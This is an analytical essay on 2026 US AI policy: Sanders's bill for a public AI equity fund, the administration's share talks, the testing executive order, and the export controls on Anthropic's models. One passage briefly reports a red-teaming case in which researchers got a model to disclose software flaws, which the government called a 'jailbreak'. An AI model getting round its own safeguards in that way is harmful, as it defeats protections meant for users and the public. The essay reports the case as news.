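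A company with $199 million in AI revenue would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe half its shares. Founders approaching the threshold would have a strong reason to stop growing their companies.

Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split off their AI business, and the fund would take half of that business only. SpaceX would have to separate xAI from its rockets, so the public's stake would be in AI. But 90 days is very short, since AT&T took almost two years to break itself up after its 1982 settlement with the government. Separating Google's AI from a search engine that depends on it could be harder. The bill also bars an AI company from being "held by" a firm in another line of business. Read literally, that would force Amazon to give up its shares in OpenAI.

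To give the fund half of its shares, a company would have to issue as many new shares as it already had. Every existing stake would shrink by half, so an employee with $1 million of stock would lose $500,000 on paper, ten times the loss from a 5% gift. The fund would receive half of each class of share, including shares with extra votes. If xAI kept SpaceX's share structure after the split, Musk's 85.1% of the votes would fall to about 42.6% and the fund would have 50%.

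Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but whenever a company later issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to give the fund an equal number. The fund would stay at 50%, and private shareholders would bear all the dilution. Suppose OpenAI had already paid the tax and then sold 14% of itself to new investors, as it did in March. The earlier private shareholders would drop from 50% to 36%, instead of the 43% they would have if the fund shared the dilution. That would make it harder for companies that need repeated rounds of funding to attract early investors.

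A company that underpaid would owe enough extra shares to bring the fund's stake to 60%. The bill also has rules to stop companies from avoiding its requirements by moving their headquarters abroad.

### Who would vote the shares

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would run the fund. The Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House would draw up lists of candidates, and the president would nominate commissioners from those lists, subject to Senate confirmation. No more than four could belong to the same party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

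The leaders of the majority in each chamber, both Republicans in June 2026, would write all seven lists, consulting senior members of the minority on five. Sanders's office describes the lists as "bipartisan". Sanders wanted to take decisions about AI away from a few billionaires, but his bill would have given Trump a large part in choosing who made them.

The commission would have to use its votes to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Its representatives on company boards could put those goals ahead of profit, and shareholders couldn't sue them for it. In the Intel deal, by contrast, the government promised to vote with the board on nearly everything. With half the votes, the fund could block any proposal that needed a majority. It could also usually win board elections, because the other shareholders would rarely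 all vote the same way.

Sanders has said that Americans must be able to slow AI down, but one clause of the bill might prevent the commission from doing so. It forbids the commission to vote its shares in competing companies in any way that coordinates their "competitive conduct". If the commission made OpenAI and Anthropic both delay their next models, either company's private shareholders could argue that it had broken this rule. If it slowed only one of them, the other would pull ahead.

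### The promised $1,000

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations, and that a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,029 for each of 340 million residents.

The $7 trillion figure is harder to check. It implies that the AI businesses covered by the bill are worth $14 trillion, but neither the press release nor the accompanying summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, lists those businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic at their spring valuations, plus SpaceX after its first day of trading, come to about $3.8 trillion. A fund holding half of that would pay only about $280 a person. Most of the $7 trillion would therefore have to come from chipmakers and from the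 AI divisions of companies like Google and Microsoft, which have no separate market price.

The estimate also assumes that the tax wouldn't lower valuations. Issuing free shares halves the price of each share without changing the company's total value. But investors would probably pay less for a company whose directors could put other goals ahead of profit.

The bill authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's value each year, less running costs. Even a $7 trillion fund would not guarantee direct payments, because Congress would have to approve the spending and could put some or all of the money into health care, education or housing instead.

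The biggest difficulty is finding $350 billion a year in cash, since many AI companies may not pay dividends for years. Dividends would have to total $700 billion a year, because the private owners of the other half of the shares would receive as much as the fund. All S&P 500 companies together paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024. The commission could press boards to pay more, but OpenAI, which expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, would have to raise the money for any dividend. If it raised the money by selling shares, it would also have to give the fund an equal number of shares for free.

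The fund could instead sell some of its shares. Under the bill, no payout may "require the sale" of the fund's shares, which seems to leave the commission free to sell them if it chooses. But if the commission sold 5% of its holding each year, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to 47.5% in the first year and to about 30% after ten. It would almost immediately lose its guaranteed power to block decisions. Sanders wants the shares to provide both control and income, but until the companies pay large dividends, the fund would have to give up some control to get more income.

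Sanders's office doesn't explain in the press release or the summary how the fund would raise the cash without selling shares. It does say that if AI valuations fell, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government". That is true only in the sense that taxpayers wouldn't have paid for the shares. The fund would bear half of any loss in the companies' value, and its payments would shrink. They would shrink faster than Alaska's because the bill averages the fund's value over one year instead of five.

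### Bannon's demand and the administration's idea

Bannon made his demand in NOTUS's first report on the talks. He took OpenAI's approach to the administration as evidence that AI companies feared public scrutiny and regulation, and said he could smell "the stench of desperation" as they rushed to sell shares to the public. He concluded that the government should refuse "tip money" and "force them to cough up 50% of the equity". The government could demand much more than 5% if the companies were as desperate as he thought, but investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 and at $1.5 trillion in its IPO that November, which is evidence against desperation.

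Nolan (2026) wrote in *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* that Bannon "went further" than Sanders, but both asked for 50%. They differed over who should get the shares. Bannon wanted them "dispersed to American citizens", which sounds more like Bessent's accounts than a government fund. Half of OpenAI at its March valuation would have been worth about $1,250 per resident. If each citizen held and voted a few shares, no official could direct the company, and the public would have much less control than under Sanders's bill. Bannon did not say how this would work.

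| | Sanders | Bannon | The administration's idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsion | A tax, with penalties for underpaying | Compulsory, by unspecified means | Companies would volunteer |
| Size | 50% | 50% | Undecided; supporters in the industry discussed 1% to 5% |
| Control | A commission votes the shares and fills board seats | Unspecified | Undecided |
| Purpose | Public control of AI, plus money for households and services | Shares for citizens | Public support for AI, and perhaps payments or children's accounts |

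Sanders described the rival approach as "5% of our profits back into the government", according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). That was inaccurate, because the talks concerned shares, not profits. A 5% stake in OpenAI was worth $42.6 billion, but the government would receive nothing from 5% of a company's profits while the company was losing money.

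Trump played down the differences when reporters on Air Force One brought up Sanders's plan. According to Axios, he said that he and Sanders had "certain things that aren't that far apart" on economics. *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) applies the same words to the two men's voters. Either way, the remark fits their shared interest in public stakes much better than the terms each wanted. Trump was hoping for gifts from companies he wanted to help grow, while Sanders wanted the power to overrule them.

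Altman asked to meet Sanders, and the two talked for nearly an hour in Sanders's Senate office in the first week of June. People with knowledge of the conversation told Cappelletti and Kim that Altman said he too wanted the public to own equity in AI companies. By their account, he couldn't support a 50% stake but hoped he and Sanders could promote the general idea together.

Sanders's team stressed that there was no agreement. The senator wanted 50% so that the public would have decision-making power, and he objected to the AI industry's election spending. His spokesman, Jeremy Slevin, said Altman "did not commit to any of those". Altman called the conversation "great". They would have found it hard to settle on a figure in between, because a 20% or 30% stake would cost OpenAI's shareholders far more than Altman's offer and still not give the public the control Sanders wanted.

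The bill lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk as supporters of an AI sovereign wealth fund, but only OpenAI had proposed one. Anthropic had only raised it as a possibility, and in the quotation from Musk, he talks about government cheques for people who lose work and doesn't mention a fund.

### How senators responded

Most of the senators' published comments came before the bill and were about Trump's idea, which Republicans largely opposed. At least a dozen Republican offices in the House and Senate opposed government stakes, according to NOTUS's *Senate Republicans Break With Trump On His AI Equity Idea*. Those offices are a small part of the party in Congress, but one Republican aide predicted near-unanimous opposition.

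Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for technology, rejected federal ownership of private companies in general. Jerry Moran of Kansas took much the same view, and Mike Rounds of South Dakota worried about the government favouring one company's product. Chalfant (2026) reported in *Debatable* that Angus King of Maine, an independent who sits with the Democrats, also opposed ownership. Cynthia Lummis was sceptical too but left some room for persuasion, telling Semafor that the idea "starts out with my nose wrinkled".

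Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican and a critic of the technology companies, disliked the thought of "big government owning Big Tech" but was "a little bit warmer" to a sovereign wealth fund. Sanders's fund would own half of each company, so it would be the kind of government ownership Hawley said he didn't want. He might accept a fund that collected a cash tax and invested it broadly. He also wanted to break up the large technology companies, which Sanders's bill would partly do.

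Chalfant named only one senator besides Sanders as a supporter, Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat. Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, was open to discussion but concerned about fairness in government contracting. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, called the Intel deal "brilliant" but wanted details before judging AI stakes.

Some conservatives feared that Trump's version of government ownership would make Sanders's look respectable. Doug Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, told NOTUS that talk of government stakes gives Sanders "some legitimacy". If the government can own 5% of OpenAI, opponents of a larger stake have to argue about its size rather than whether the government should own shares at all.

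### What the polls found

The proposal had much more support among the public than in the Senate, at least when pollsters described the shares as belonging to the public. For its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), Verasight asked 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June whether they supported legislation that would make AI companies hand over half their stock to "a fund owned by the American public". Half the sample read that "a Senator" had proposed it, and the other half read that Sanders had.

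Support was 69% among the 849 people who saw no name and 64% among the 841 who saw Sanders's name. Each result has a margin of error of about four points, so the gap could be chance. The name seemed to matter more to Republicans, whose support fell from 59% to 48%, according to Verasight's own analysis, *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

The 69% probably overstates firm support. Verasight offered no "not sure" option on this question, although a third or more of respondents chose that option on several other questions in the same survey. Only 21% strongly supported the unnamed senator's proposal. The question also didn't mention the government's role in voting the shares.

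In a CNBC poll on federal ownership of American companies in general, 19% of voters called it appropriate, 49% did not and 32% were undecided, Opinion Today reported. CNBC didn't ask about AI, so the two results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that support for public stakes depends heavily on whether people picture the owner as the public or the federal government.

### The bill's progress

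Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), S. 4825, on 18 June, and the Senate sent it to the Finance Committee the same day, according to FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026). It had no listed cosponsors on 19 June. It was still in committee in mid-August, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), and it is unclear whether the committee has acted on it since. Roll Call judged it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. If it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

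## How the talks fit the administration's AI policy that month

Sanders needed Congress to pass a law, but the Trump administration was already making AI policy without one. On 2 June, two days before NOTUS reported the share talks, Trump signed an executive order on testing AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The share talks originated separately from both measures, and there is no good evidence that officials planned the three together. But several people handled all three, which makes it easier to see the problems that could arise if the government regulated companies it partly owned.

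### The executive order on testing

The order was a reaction to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The announcement alarmed some officials in an administration that had until then tried to minimise AI regulation, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*.

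By May, officials had drafted an order that would let developers submit models to security agencies up to 90 days before release. Trump called off the signing on 21 May, when technology executives were already travelling to the ceremony. David Sacks, Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had called him to object, as Kahn reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026). Sacks had reportedly indicated earlier that week that he wouldn't oppose the plan, but he then told Trump that voluntary testing would work like a licensing system and that a later administration could make it compulsory. Anthropic and OpenAI had supported the draft.

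Trump signed the order twelve days later, with the 90 days cut to 30. Little else seems to have changed, since Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, describes the signed text as nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May.

Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using a classified test of its hacking abilities. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

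The order's 30 days come before the first outside partners receive the model, and the public may have to wait much longer. The order limits the government's head start over those partners but not the total delay. Many accounts wrongly describe the 30 days as coming before public release, including Michigan Public and *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at King & Spalding.

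Section 3(c) rules out using the order to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This gave up very little because, as Just Security pointed out, Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement without authority from Congress. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight, but Stopped at the Trailhead*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the order still sets up something a compulsory system would need, a government test of when a model becomes dangerous.

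Senator Josh Hawley wanted to make reporting and monitoring compulsory immediately. The White House insisted that it was not overseeing AI models, because oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", according to Daily and colleagues. Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration took two models off the market.

### The export controls on Anthropic

The models were Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 for the general public with safeguards against misuse. The Commerce Department had reportedly tested Fable before its release and had not told Anthropic to hold it back. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* pieces together what happened next from press reports, many of which relied on unnamed sources.

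Researchers at Amazon got Fable to disclose flaws in some software code. An independent security expert thought the findings were minor, but Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised them on a call with administration officials. The officials asked Amazon to speak to Treasury Secretary Bessent. The government then gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models.

Anthropic argued that the findings were not a serious concern, but Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, were not persuaded. Trump approved export controls, which Commerce Secretary Lutnick imposed. Anthropic's Dario Amodei reportedly objected that the company couldn't make the model available under the controls, and Lutnick replied that this was their purpose.

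The formal order is better documented than the phone calls. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including people in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied.

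The government had told Anthropic about a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic said this essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it, and that other public models could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but outside security experts, led by Meta's former security chief Alex Stamos, also urged the government to restore access because they thought the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers.

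The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce had often done this for chip sales to China, but it had never used the power this broadly.

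It is doubtful that using an AI model counts as an export. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export". But a customer who logs in to Fable has access only to answers the model hasn't yet written, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access is not a release. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog therefore found the export rules an awkward fit. Commerce could have had a clearer basis under a Biden-era rule that would have put model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on its control list, but it rescinded that rule in May 2025.

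In late June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", according to a letter quoted in Fortune (2026). He lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide again the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick warned that he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

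### The limits on GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead gave the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this "the long-term default" but accepted it as the quickest way to a wider release. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

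The request came two weeks after the government had shown what it could do to a competitor's product. Nobody imposed export controls on OpenAI, but the company would have known that refusing might hurt its business.

In mid-July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun dictating which organisations could use the newest models, a choice developers had previously made. A White House official denied that the White House approved private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The two statements are compatible if officials controlled only early access, as described in the executive order.

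### Who made the decisions

Bessent had led much of the response to Mythos since the spring, when he called in bank chief executives to discuss the risks. The executive order put the Treasury in charge of a new clearinghouse for software flaws and made it one of three departments designing the testing system. Commerce had only a consulting role. Semafor reported that officials told Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tested models, to stop testing while they carried out the order.

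Lutnick regained his influence ten days later because Commerce is responsible for export controls. The head of the Commerce testing centre attended the government's 15 June meeting with Anthropic's staff about the controls, but Treasury officials reportedly did not.

| Matter | Officials with the main roles | Could the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing order, 2 June | Bessent, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency | Yes |
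| Controls on Anthropic, 12 June | Trump approved them and Lutnick imposed them, after Bessent and Cairncross had pressed Anthropic | No |
| Limits on GPT-5.6, 26 June | OpenAI named no official, but Lutnick had reportedly warned Altman | Formally, yes |
| Share talks | Bessent and Lutnick, with rival plans for the shares | Yes |

### Dealmaking, state control or no common plan

Trump may still have wanted light regulation and been adding business deals to it. The testing order fits this reading because it is voluntary, Trump had shortened the review after technology executives complained, and the order's opening section praises the administration for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on developers. The share talks fit too, since companies would volunteer their shares and the government had already invested directly in at least ten companies, by NOTUS's count. If the shares made AI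 more popular, as Trump hoped, they would also reduce the pressure on him to regulate it.

The Anthropic controls are hard to describe as light regulation. They ended somewhat like a deal, with Anthropic making promises to a cabinet secretary. But the company was negotiating to get its own product back, and it had received no such demand before 12 June.

The controls are the best evidence for a second interpretation, that the administration was turning towards state control. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), published the day Lutnick lifted the controls, treated the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI as a single shift in policy. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing system, because the government had acted after release and without an agreed standard.

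The administration finished its testing framework in early August but didn't publish it. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argued that the framework was voluntary in name only, given what had happened to Anthropic. The think tank often opposes Trump, but this argument is similar to the one Sacks had made privately in May. The framework was still secret in October, when Conner returned to the subject in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

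The state-control interpretation explains the testing policy much better than it explains the share talks. Altman had pitched the idea of government stakes in early 2025, more than a year before Mythos caused alarm, and supporters in the industry were discussing stakes of 1% to 5%. A government that can force a company to withdraw a model within hours would gain little control from holding 5% of the company's votes.

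It is also unclear whether the controls were part of a general policy or a quarrel with one company. The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, and the White House was annoyed that Anthropic had given a South Korean telecoms company access to Mythos without telling officials. Adam Thierer, a technology analyst who favours free markets, thought the priority had become "taking down Anthropic", according to R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). The limits on GPT-5.6 eleven days later are evidence against that view, though the administration treated OpenAI much more gently.

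The lack of a common plan best explains the events of June. Altman started the share talks, Mythos prompted the testing order, and a call from Amazon led to the controls. Trump rejected one version of the order and signed a very similar one twelve days later. Officials sidelined the Commerce Department's testers, then put Commerce in charge of the most drastic action the government had ever taken against an AI model. Bessent and Lutnick disagreed about what to do with the shares, though no company had yet agreed to give any.

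Before the order, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had suggested reviewing AI models the way the government reviews new drugs. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles publicly corrected him, saying Trump was not "in the business of picking winners and losers." Two weeks after Kahn reported this, Trump told reporters that the public might become a partner in AI companies. Those statements can be reconciled, but it seems likely that nobody had tried to reconcile them.

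OpenAI was discussing a gift of shares with the same officials whose clearance it was waiting for. Even if the two matters began separately, this would have put pressure on the company, whether or not anyone mentioned them together.

### Were the controls leverage for equity?

Semafor's reporter suggested on 17 June that the Anthropic controls "could prove a stepping stone" to public ownership if Trump chose to threaten companies instead of persuading them. This was conjecture, made in the part of the article reserved for the reporter's own views. No source in the article said an official had linked the controls to equity stakes.

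Later events don't support this idea. The commitments Anthropic made to get the controls lifted all concerned security. In early July, after Fable had returned, an unnamed source was still denying that the company had held equity talks. If Lutnick had wanted shares, 30 June was the obvious time to ask for them, because he gave up much of his leverage that day.

The controls could still give the government leverage over AI companies in future. A Commerce Department lawyer had warned Intel's finance chief of unspecified consequences if the board rejected a government stake, and Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls on Anthropic. Even without an explicit threat, an AI company's executives could remember the June 2026 controls when the government asked for a favour. But this is not evidence that anyone imposed the controls to gain leverage.

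### The owner as regulator

Nat Purser of Public Knowledge objected to the share plan on the grounds that the government would be "a shareholder and a regulator at the same time". Senator Angus King made the same point with a question, asking whether lawmakers would pass a rule that "might impinge on the profitability" of a company they partly owned, Chalfant reported. Their argument has four steps:

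1. The government owns shares whose value depends on how well an AI company does.
2. Some safety decisions reduce that value.
3. The people who make those decisions care about the government's shares, or answer to someone who does.
4. They will therefore sometimes allow something that they would otherwise have stopped.

If the government owned 5% of OpenAI at its March valuation of $852 billion, and blocking a new model reduced the company's value by 10%, the public would lose $4.26 billion of the total $85.2 billion loss. With a 50% stake, as under Sanders's bill, the public would lose $42.6 billion.

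A 10% fall is plausible for a permanent ban on a company's best model, but probably too large for a short one. Anthropic lost its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, and investors still valued it about 55% higher at its November IPO than in May.

It is less certain that officials would care about the loss. The $4.26 billion is about $12.50 per American, or what the federal government spends in roughly five hours. The conflict of interest is more political than budgetary. A budget official could ignore a loss of that size, but a president who has boasted about his profit on Intel might not. If households were expecting cheques from the fund, they would also have reason to complain about a ban.

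Even large shareholders don't always put their investment first. Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic, yet its chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the concerns that led to the controls. He may not have expected such a drastic response, though, and Amazon was also investing in OpenAI.

Another problem with the argument is that a regulator who weighs all the costs of a ban already counts the full $85.2 billion, whoever owns the shares. Moving 5% of the shares to the public doesn't raise the ban's cost to the country, so it distorts the decision only if officials mind a public loss more than a private one. They probably would, since voters can blame them for it.

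Owning shares in some AI companies could also make the government too harsh towards the others. If it had held shares in OpenAI but not Anthropic on 12 June, it would have stood to gain financially if Anthropic's customers looked for another supplier. People were already speculating that the administration had singled Anthropic out. If the government had owned shares in Anthropic's main rival, they could have suggested a financial motive, even if no official had thought about the money.

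Supporters of a stake have four possible replies, and none of them removes the whole problem.

The government could make its stake passive by taking shares without votes, or by promising to vote with the board as it did at Intel. This would limit its influence over the company but wouldn't address Purser's concern about the company's influence over the government. The government would lose the same $4.26 billion whether or not its stake was passive.

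**Putting the shares in an independent fund** would mean that safety officials don't manage the shares and the fund's managers have no say in safety decisions. This helps if junior officials decide which models are safe, but in June the president approved the controls after his Treasury Secretary had pressed Anthropic to withdraw the models. Independent managers could not stop a president from caring about the fund's value. They also wouldn't solve King's problem, because Congress would both write the safety laws and decide how to spend the fund's income.

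Moon reported that Altman's idea was for the government to take the same stake in every developer. This is the best answer to favouritism, because gains on one developer would offset losses on another. But the fund would lose more from a rule that applied to all of them. Five per cent of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX was worth about $191 billion in June, so a safety law that reduced all three valuations by 10% would cost the public $19.1 billion. The fund would also profit if the government protected those companies from newcomers in which the fund had no stake.

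The government already has an interest in companies' profits through the 21% federal corporate tax. If OpenAI's $852 billion valuation represented only future profits after tax at that rate, the government's tax claim on the same profits would be worth about $226 billion. A 10% fall in the valuation would then cost the government $22.6 billion in future tax, more than five times the $4.26 billion it would lose on a 5% stake. Anyone who thinks the stake would corrupt safety decisions has to explain why the larger tax interest doesn't already do so.

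The government taxes all profitable companies, so it has little reason to care which of them wins. It may also have to wait many years to collect tax from OpenAI, because the company is losing money. Nobody publishes a daily price for that future tax revenue, whereas a shareholding in a listed company has a price that journalists can quote an hour after a safety announcement. The size of the government's financial interest therefore matters less than how visible it is and whether it favours particular companies.

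The least harmful design would combine the first three replies, with equal, non-voting stakes held by an independent fund. That would deal with most of the favouritism but still give the government a reason to go easy on the whole industry. At 5%, this reason would probably be weaker than those it already has, such as competition with China and the effect of AI spending on the economy, but at 50% it would be much harder to dismiss.

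### Four other objections

The share plan had critics beyond the usual opponents of big government. Liz Shuler, who leads the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, told Semafor that she was also sceptical. Four of the objections concern how government ownership would affect the state, public purchasing and the market.

Responding to Sanders's plan on 5 June, David Sacks warned that a "central government AI" could watch Americans, rewrite history and make access to services depend on approved behaviour, according to *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026). He joked that AI chief executives almost deserved the plan as a "stupidity tax" for frightening the public about job losses.

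The best answer to Sacks is that a small stake without votes would give officials no right to see users' conversations or change a model's answers. They are more likely to get that power from security laws, contracts or pressure on a company that needs their approval. In June the government gained a say over who could use the most advanced models without owning shares in their developers. Sacks's warning applies much better to Sanders's bill, under which a public commission would hold half the votes. Sacks could still reply that small stakes tend to grow, as he had argued voluntary testing would, and he turned out to be largely right about testing.

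Senator Mike Rounds did not want the government to "get stuck with one company or two companies" and then discover a better one. The industry changes quickly enough to make this a real risk. If the government had accepted shares only from OpenAI when Altman first pitched the idea, it would have had no stake in Anthropic, which had overtaken OpenAI in value by May 2026.

Holding a stake in every leading developer would mostly address Rounds's concern, provided that the fund had a rule for adding new ones. Permission to sell would also mostly address it. If the shares were donated, choosing the second-best company would mean a smaller gain rather than a loss. But Rounds was thinking of the product's quality as well as the return, and a government that owned shares in OpenAI might be slow to admit that a competitor's model was better.

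Senator Tim Kaine, who was open to discussing the idea, raised a similar concern. He said companies competing with firms the Defense Department had invested in already felt that officials would "put their thumb on the scale". Some might stop bidding, which would leave the government with fewer and worse offers.

If the government owned 5% of OpenAI, its financial incentive to favour the company could be much larger than its share of the profit on a contract. If OpenAI made a 20% profit on a $1 billion contract, the government's share would be $10 million, or 1% of the price, which would not cover an overpayment of even 2%. But the contract could also raise the value of the stake. OpenAI's March valuation was about 65 times its 2025 revenue. If investors valued a lasting $1 billion a year from the government at the same multiple, the contract would add $65 billion to OpenAI's value and about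 $3.3 billion to the public stake, though investors would probably be more cautious than that about a single customer.

Equal stakes would again help, because the fund would benefit whichever developer won a contract. The government could also keep the fund's managers out of purchasing decisions and publish its reasons for each large award. These measures would not protect small companies outside the fund, the bidders to whom Kaine's objection best applies.

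Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute objected on principle to the government choosing "preferred companies" and investing in them, which she thought could intrude on private enterprise and the free market. The best reply is that the plan NOTUS described was quite different from most government investment, because taxpayers would provide no money, every developer could take part, and companies could decline.

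The last of those points became less convincing on 12 June. A chief executive who refused to give up shares could already expect to lose the president's goodwill. From that day, chief executives also knew that the Commerce Secretary could cut off every customer's access to a model in a single evening without publishing a reason. A company may still give shares voluntarily to a government with that power, but its shareholders would have difficulty telling whether the gift was voluntary.
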